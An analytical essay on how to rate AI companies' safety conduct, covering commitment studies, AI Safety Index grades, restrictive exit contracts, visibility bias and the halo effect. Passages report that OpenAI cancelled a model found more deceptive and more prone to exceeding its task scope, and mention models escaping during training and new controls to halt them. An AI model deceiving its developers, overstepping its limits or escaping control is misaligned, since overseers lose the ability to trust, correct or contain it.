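OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, in a study of whether sixteen companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. The average was 52%, and Apple came last with 13%. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one they could confirm from a document it had published.

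This result reflects what OpenAI published more than how it behaved. Wang and colleagues used only information that companies had chosen to disclose, and excluded leaks and press reports. For example, reports that the Superalignment team never got its promised computing power could not have lowered OpenAI's score on the indicator for whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. The researchers also used nothing published after 31 December 2024, so the study covers only the first few months of the forecast period, along with much that OpenAI had done before the scandals.

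OpenAI's lead in the risk assessment domain of the July 2026 index is better evidence, because that domain covers the tests a company has run on its main models. Reviewers credited OpenAI with a broader set of tests and more varied outside testers than its competitors. Its lead was small, though, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same grade, a C+. A company can also test its released models well while failing to contain the ones it is still developing.

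In 2026 OpenAI also had to act on an unusually specific commitment. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might reach it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had slowed down and paused some reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold and described the safeguards it would need.

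By this account, OpenAI roughly followed its rule. But the company decided for itself when a model had reached the threshold and which safeguards were good enough, and its controls failed again less than three weeks later. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, but in August 2026, when it already had the preliminary evidence, it was still preparing a new version.

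At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

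The cancellation is the hardest fact to reconcile with the forecast, because a company that put "shiny products" first would probably have released the model. Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit", but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone. A sceptic could reply that the company was under intense scrutiny after the September escape, and that customers don't want a deceptive model either. The cancellation is also mixed evidence, because OpenAI had itself trained the badly behaved model it was willing to hold back.

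### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic and xAI both had few recorded controversies of this kind by mid-2024, so a rater who counted such controversies would have placed both above OpenAI. The table gives some of their grades from the July 2026 index, which help show whether the 2024 record was a useful guide.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | C | B− | F |
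| Safety frameworks | C+ | B− | D |
| Information sharing | B− | B+ | D |

The rater would have been right about Anthropic, which led five of the six domains. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if competitors did not. Such a commitment is one of the most demanding a developer can make, and the Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to restore it.

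Reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the model. The company had earlier given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, so it was not simply careless about military use. Its treatment of staff would not have helped a rater foresee either the dropped commitment or the military controversy.

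The rater would have been wrong about xAI. By July 2026 xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh overall, and failed the current harms domain after people used Grok to make sexualised images of others. The institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, and no procedure linking worrying results to decisions about releasing models. In 2024 xAI was about a year old, so its lack of scandals was weak evidence that it would behave well.

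The result is similar for the whole index. On current harms, OpenAI received a lower grade than Anthropic, the same grade as Google DeepMind and a higher grade than the other six companies. A prediction that it would do worse than all eight would therefore have been right only about Anthropic. But the institute collected its evidence before OpenAI's models broke out in the summer, so its next edition may be less favourable to OpenAI.

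### Governance grades and current harms

Supporters of scoring governance might point to a different pattern in the July 2026 index, where companies with better governance grades also tended to have better grades for current harms. The table ranks the nine companies on both and gives tied companies the average of the places they share.

| Company | Governance | Rank | Current harms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
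| Anthropic | B | 1 | B− | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | 2 | C | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 3 | C | 2.5 |
| Meta | D+ | 4 | D− | 6.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 5 | C− | 4.5 |
| Z.ai | F | 7.5 | C− | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 7.5 | D− | 6.5 |
| xAI | F | 7.5 | F | 8.5 |
| Mistral | F | 7.5 | F | 8.5 |

A rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree. The average rank is 5, so Anthropic is 4 places from the average on both lists, and its two distances multiply to 16. Adding up these products for all nine companies, with a minus sign where a company is above average on one list and below it on the other, gives 47. The squared distances add up to 55 for governance and 58 for current harms. The correlation is therefore:

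47 / √(55 × 58) ≈ 0.83

With nine companies, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this strong, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.96, and it is calculated as if the nine companies were a random sample, which they are not. Much of the correlation also comes from the gap between the three leading companies and the other six. Among those six, the correlation is only about 0.35.

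The 0.83 correlation doesn't show that scandals predict harm, either, because the governance grade mostly measures other things. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed governance without a reported case of retaliation. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had track records inconsistent with their whistleblowing policies. Yet those four averaged 1.6 points for current harms on the institute's grading scale, better than the other five companies' average of 1.0. That difference doesn't show that retaliation makes products safer.

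Both sets of grades also come from the same round of evidence, so neither predicts the other. A test of prediction would compare governance grades from one year with harms from a later year, excluding harms the reviewers already knew about when they graded governance.

The governance and current harms grades aren't independent, either. The institute drew its reviewers for both domains from one panel, whose members could consult the same evidence. A reviewer with a good general opinion of a company may grade it generously on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Governance grades correlate more strongly with grades in the other four domains than with those for current harms. The rank correlation is 0.93 with information sharing, 0.90 with safety frameworks, and 0.87 with both existential safety and risk assessment. Companies that did well in one domain tended to do well in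 all of them, perhaps because they are better run, they publish more, or the reviewers think well of them.

### Whether exposure led to reform

A scandal could also be a poor predictor of later conduct because the company changes once the scandal becomes public. Suppose 10 of 20 companies forbid departing staff to criticise them. Journalists expose four of the ten, and three of those four drop the ban. One of the four exposed companies (25%) then still has a ban, compared with six of the other 16 (38%). A rater who marked down the exposed companies would penalise the group now less likely to forbid criticism.

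OpenAI's whistleblowing policy fits this explanation. The company's April 2025 framework links to a copy of the policy dated October 2024, five months after Kelsey Piper's articles about the exit agreements and almost a year before SB 53 became law in California. The statute therefore can't explain the original policy, though it probably explains some of what came later. The January 2026 version of the policy says staff can report violations of SB 53 to the state attorney general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company's safety practices match Californian and European requirements.

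The reforms after 2024 were also narrow. OpenAI fixed its contracts and published a policy for staff who raise concerns, but the complaints about rushed tests and missing safety reports came a year later. By then, a rater could reasonably have stopped deducting points for the exit agreements while still having good reason to worry about OpenAI's testing.

Exposure seems to have prompted broader changes in 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them. OpenAI says it has since cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes address the failures directly, but so did OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident,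 which Kahn reported proved insufficient.

Some improvement would be likely even without reform, because of regression to the mean. Raters tend to notice a company when it is behaving unusually badly, and if its conduct varies from year to year, it will usually look better later. With only one company and one scandal of this kind, there is no way to tell how much of OpenAI's improvement was due to exposure, to the law and to chance.

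OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is a harder test of whether it now treats staff differently. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal, which they deny, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to worry about security.

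Both sides could cite the whistleblowing policy, which lists using unauthorised communication channels and disclosing information to third parties as misconduct but also encourages staff to raise concerns about gaps in alignment work and testing. If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are compatible with real reform. But if OpenAI punished the researchers for helping an outside investigation, the 2024 scandal predicted how the company treats safety staff better than its published policy did.

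About six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. One of the groups is METR. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, says he was dismissed for communicating with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for talking to employees and publishing findings. A company that wanted to keep METR uninformed would be unlikely to invite it in, but the programme is still a pilot, and the assessors depend on OpenAI for access.

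## Whether the public record treats companies alike

Mistreatment of staff is currently more likely to become public at some AI companies than at others, so raters can't fairly compare how companies treat their staff. Outsiders know far more about OpenAI than about DeepSeek, and they learned about restrictive contracts at Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind largely by chance. Raters can judge some well-documented cases, but they can learn little about which company behaves worst by counting cases.

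### Why some companies have longer records

When AI Lab Watch published its list of integrity incidents, one reader was pleasantly surprised by how short the Google DeepMind section was. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the list, advised reading only a little into that. One reason was that Stein-Perlman lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and moved in circles that heard a lot about Anthropic. The other was that OpenAI and Anthropic talked more publicly about safety and made more commitments, which Stein-Perlman thought was good but gave them more promises to break. Stein-Perlman knew of no incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, because xAI never talked about safety, and warned readers not to infer that the company was trustworthy.

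Both reasons lead to visibility bias, the error that occurs because some companies' troubles become public more easily than others'. A rater with more contacts in London could correct for the first. The second is harder to correct, because a company that breaks two of its twenty promises will have more broken promises on its record than a company that breaks its only one.

A company's size and age also affect its record, because a large, old company has had more people and more time for disputes to arise. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed nine items for OpenAI under its track-record indicator, seven for Meta, five for Google, one for Anthropic, and none for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The Google and Meta entries covered each company as a whole, including the many employees who did not work on AI. Google's went back to 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded.

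The institute says it applied the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company in 2026. That makes the effort equal, but a search can't find a dispute that nobody reported. In 2025 the institute warned that its findings on how openly companies discuss extreme risks were "likely biased/skewed by the prominence of different media reports". It gave no such warning for the track-record indicator, which also depends heavily on the press.

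Visibility doesn't explain every difference. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco and compete for the same researchers, and Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic attracted particular attention there. The gap between Anthropic's one item and OpenAI's nine is therefore more informative than the gap between OpenAI's nine and DeepSeek's none.

### What an empty record shows

In July 2026, reviewers disagreed over whether the empty entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral were mildly reassuring or left nothing to judge. An empty record is more reassuring when a problem would probably have become public.

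As an invented example, suppose that 30% of AI companies punish staff who raise concerns, and that journalists who cover a company closely would discover this 80% of the time. If they report nothing, the chance that the company punishes such staff falls to about 8%. If journalists would discover it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 28%. Both groups of reviewers could therefore have a point, because an empty record is real evidence about a company under close scrutiny but almost no evidence about one that outsiders can't see into.

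DeepSeek is closer to the second case. The institute cited a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to engage with the media without approval, and DeepSeek's chief executive rarely speaks in public. Mistral's empty record is probably somewhat more informative, since the company is French and EU law gives whistleblowers some protection if they go to the press.

A contract that silences people can also keep controversies out of the public record, as OpenAI's exit agreement did until it leaked. Such a clause makes the company look better the more effectively it silences people.

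### Restrictive contracts at other companies

Anthropic had also asked some departing staff not to criticise it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the online forum LessWrong in mid-2024 that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said this routine use "conflicts with our mission" and that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their clause nine days before that date. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's post reporting that Anthropic began removing the terms only after the public criticism of OpenAI.

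Anthropic's terms were milder in one respect. According to McCandlish, the company never tied them to vested equity, so nobody risked losing pay they had already earned. But at least some of the agreements were also secret. McCandlish wrote that some had been "unclear" about whether people could mention having signed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade it. McCandlish then said in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. He added that everyone was now free to say they had signed one, though Anthropic would still honour obligations such as those in mutual agreements.

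In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's track-record entry for Anthropic listed only McCandlish's statement. The entry described the old practice and its withdrawal, but not Habryka's objection. A year later, the institute's recap mentioned only the company's "public renouncement" of the clauses. Reviewers therefore saw the restriction presented as a reform, though it might have lowered Anthropic's marks if a journalist had found it first.

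Meta's agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams stayed out of public view for more than seven years. According to her court complaint, *SWW Complaint* (2026), Meta dismissed her in August 2017 and had her sign a ban on "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its executives and its employees. She says she had to sign before Meta would let her claim back more than $300,000 in approved business costs. The ban attracted attention in 2025, when she published her memoir and Meta went to arbitration. KQED reported that an emergency arbitrator found Meta was likely to win on the contract. Meta told KQED that the book contained false accusations and that it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

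She sued in June 2026 to lift the arbitration order, arguing that she had signed under duress. The index describes the $50,000 per breach as a fine, but it is the damages Meta is seeking, according to her lawsuit as reported by Fortune (2026). Meta argues that she agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

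Outsiders know about this case because a former employee broke her non-disparagement agreement and Meta responded. Far more people signed similar agreements. In 2024 a judge at the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that the separation agreements Meta gave to more than 7,000 people in its 2022 layoffs were illegal. Former staff who signed and kept quiet don't appear in any list of incidents. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who had described political manipulation on Facebook, turned down a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and later testified to the British Parliament. In July 2026 reviewers gave Meta a D+ for governance and wrote that its record was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement".

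Google DeepMind has used non-compete clauses to stop departing staff from joining competitors. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that the clauses often lasted six months for staff on projects such as its Gemini models, and a year for some senior researchers. Some received full pay while they waited. British courts enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, but California bans them, so AI companies there have less opportunity to use them. Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Has a Weapon in the AI Talent Wars* (2025) reproduces part of the Business Insider article, in which four former employees asked to remain anonymous because they were not permitted to share these details.

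The institute did not list the non-competes in its July 2025 or July 2026 entry for Google, so they probably had no effect on the grade. A rater could defend leaving them out, since a non-compete does not stop anyone from warning the public. But a researcher who can't take a similar job for a year may hesitate to resign over safety, although full pay makes the wait easier.

| Company | Restriction | How outsiders learned of it | Treatment in the AI Safety Index |
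|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ban on criticism, with vested equity at stake | Leaked documents | Listed as part of a troubled record |
| Anthropic | Ban on criticism in severance agreements and some contracts | A co-founder's statement, after OpenAI's scandal | Listed mainly as a reform |
| Meta | Ban on criticism in severance agreements | A labour case and a dispute over a memoir | Reviewers held it against the company |
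| Google DeepMind | Delay before joining a competitor | Anonymous former employees | Not listed |

The different treatment is partly deserved. OpenAI put earned pay at risk, and Meta is still enforcing its clause. But outsiders did not first learn of any of these contracts from a rater asking every company the same question. The institute reports no exit terms for the other five companies in the index. Those companies may have no such terms, or their former staff may be obeying them.

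### How a general impression affects other scores

A company's well-known scandals can also influence its scores on unrelated matters, through the halo effect. The best measurements of this effect come from the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that investors use.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. ESG raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

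The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Differences in how raters measured the same category accounted for 56% of it. One rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. A further 38% came from covering different categories, and 6% from giving them different weights. If AI ratings are similar, agreeing on whether to include governance episodes would remove some of the disagreement, but raters would still have to agree on how to measure them.

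Berg and colleagues also found what they call a "rater effect". A rater that scored a company well on human rights, for instance, also tended to score it well on product safety, beyond what the other raters' scores would suggest. Knowing only which company each score was for explained 22% of the variation in category scores. Adding how each rater tended to score each company raised this to 38%. In a second test, which also allowed for companies being good at some things and bad at others, the same addition raised the explained share from 47% to 62%. A rater's overall view of a company therefore accounted for about 15% or 16% of the variation.

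The study doesn't establish why. Rating agencies may assign each analyst to particular companies, so one person's opinion of a company affects its score in every category. Some agencies also refuse to give a good score when a company leaves a question unanswered, however well it performs. A company that ignores questionnaires would then score badly in every category, even if no one were prejudiced against it.

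The first explanation applies less to the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers grade all nine companies side by side, one domain at a time. But the same reviewer can grade several domains, and the grading sheets name the companies. Suppose OpenAI's scandals led every reviewer to mark it down by one step, such as from a C+ to a C, in each of the five domains other than governance. That would lower its overall score by 5 × 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.25 points, more than the 0.17 points that depend on its whole track record. Nobody has shown that this happened. But if it did, removing the track-record indicator would leave most of the scandals' influence in place.

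### How raters could even out the evidence

The easiest remedy is to ask every company for blank copies of the agreements it gives departing staff, including the terms on severance, equity and non-competes. An executive could confirm in writing that the company uses no other version. The Future of Life Institute's survey already covers whistleblowing, but none of its July 2026 track-record entries cites an exit agreement supplied by a company. Four of the nine companies ignored the survey, so some would probably refuse this request. Managers can also offer one person different terms, as OpenAI did with a man who would not sign. Former staff could expose a false copy if the company had released them from any duty of secrecy.

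Anonymous staff surveys would reveal fear that never leads to a dispute. The institute's benchmark of 70% of staff feeling able to raise concerns depends on such surveys, but the institute cites none. Results for small teams would be imprecise. If 46 people answered, the average number per site in the nuclear study, and 70% felt safe, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. A survey of that size could distinguish a company where staff feel safe from one where they are afraid, but not 70% from 60%. An outside group would also need to run the same survey at every company, since a company that surveyed its own staff could choose to publish only flattering results.

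To interpret departures, raters need to know how many people stayed. Some comparable data now exist, although the July 2026 index does not use them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people in these roles for each one who left, Meta hired three and Anthropic hired 22. Google DeepMind was hiring about two for each one who left by the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

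These ratios can mislead, because fast-growing companies look better. If two companies each start with 100 people and lose ten, one that hires 20 has a ratio of 2 to 1, while one that hires 100 has a ratio of 10 to 1. Raters can correct for growth:

departures as a share of starting staff = growth rate ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

Zeki found that research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If 2025 was a typical year, OpenAI lost about 0.97 ÷ 4.7 = 21% of its starting staff and Anthropic about 1.52 ÷ 21 = 7%. Growth therefore doesn't account for Anthropic's advantage. But Zeki relies on public information and may undercount, and its published figures don't separate safety researchers from other staff. Current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the recent exits to factors such as competitors' pay and low morale, so a high exit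 rate need not mean that people are leaving over safety.

Raters could count safety staff themselves. Zeki did something similar for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and found that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors had left. A rater could take each company's safety papers from a given year and check how many of their authors still worked at the company two years later. This would miss staff who don't publish and work poorly at companies that publish little, but it would apply the same rule to every company.

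Hiding company names from reviewers would address the halo effect directly. The AI Safety Index does not do this, and for some evidence it would be pointless, because any reviewer would recognise a company whose chief executive lost his job and returned within days. It could work for whistleblowing policies, safety frameworks and some test results if product names were hidden too. The institute could also give half its reviewers redacted evidence and compare their grades with the others'. If companies with famous scandals scored better when reviewers didn't know who they were, the difference would be a rough measure of the halo effect. With only seven reviewers, the institute would need several editions to be confident in the result.

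When there is no evidence, the institute gives whistleblowing policies zero but leaves the score for the track-record indicator to reviewers. A rater could instead mark an item as unknown and publish the range of scores the company might deserve. With equal weights, even an excellent track record would raise DeepSeek's overall score from 0.47 to at most 0.64 and Mistral's from 0.33 to 0.50. Both would still fail, so marking their treatment of staff as unknown would not change their overall grades.

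Marking items as unknown could reward secrecy, because a company that hid a harsh contract would score better than one that admitted to it. A rater can limit this by first asking the company for the information and, if the company withholds it, deducting marks once, under a separate disclosure indicator. DeepSeek would then lose marks for refusing to show its exit agreement, without the rater having to guess its terms.
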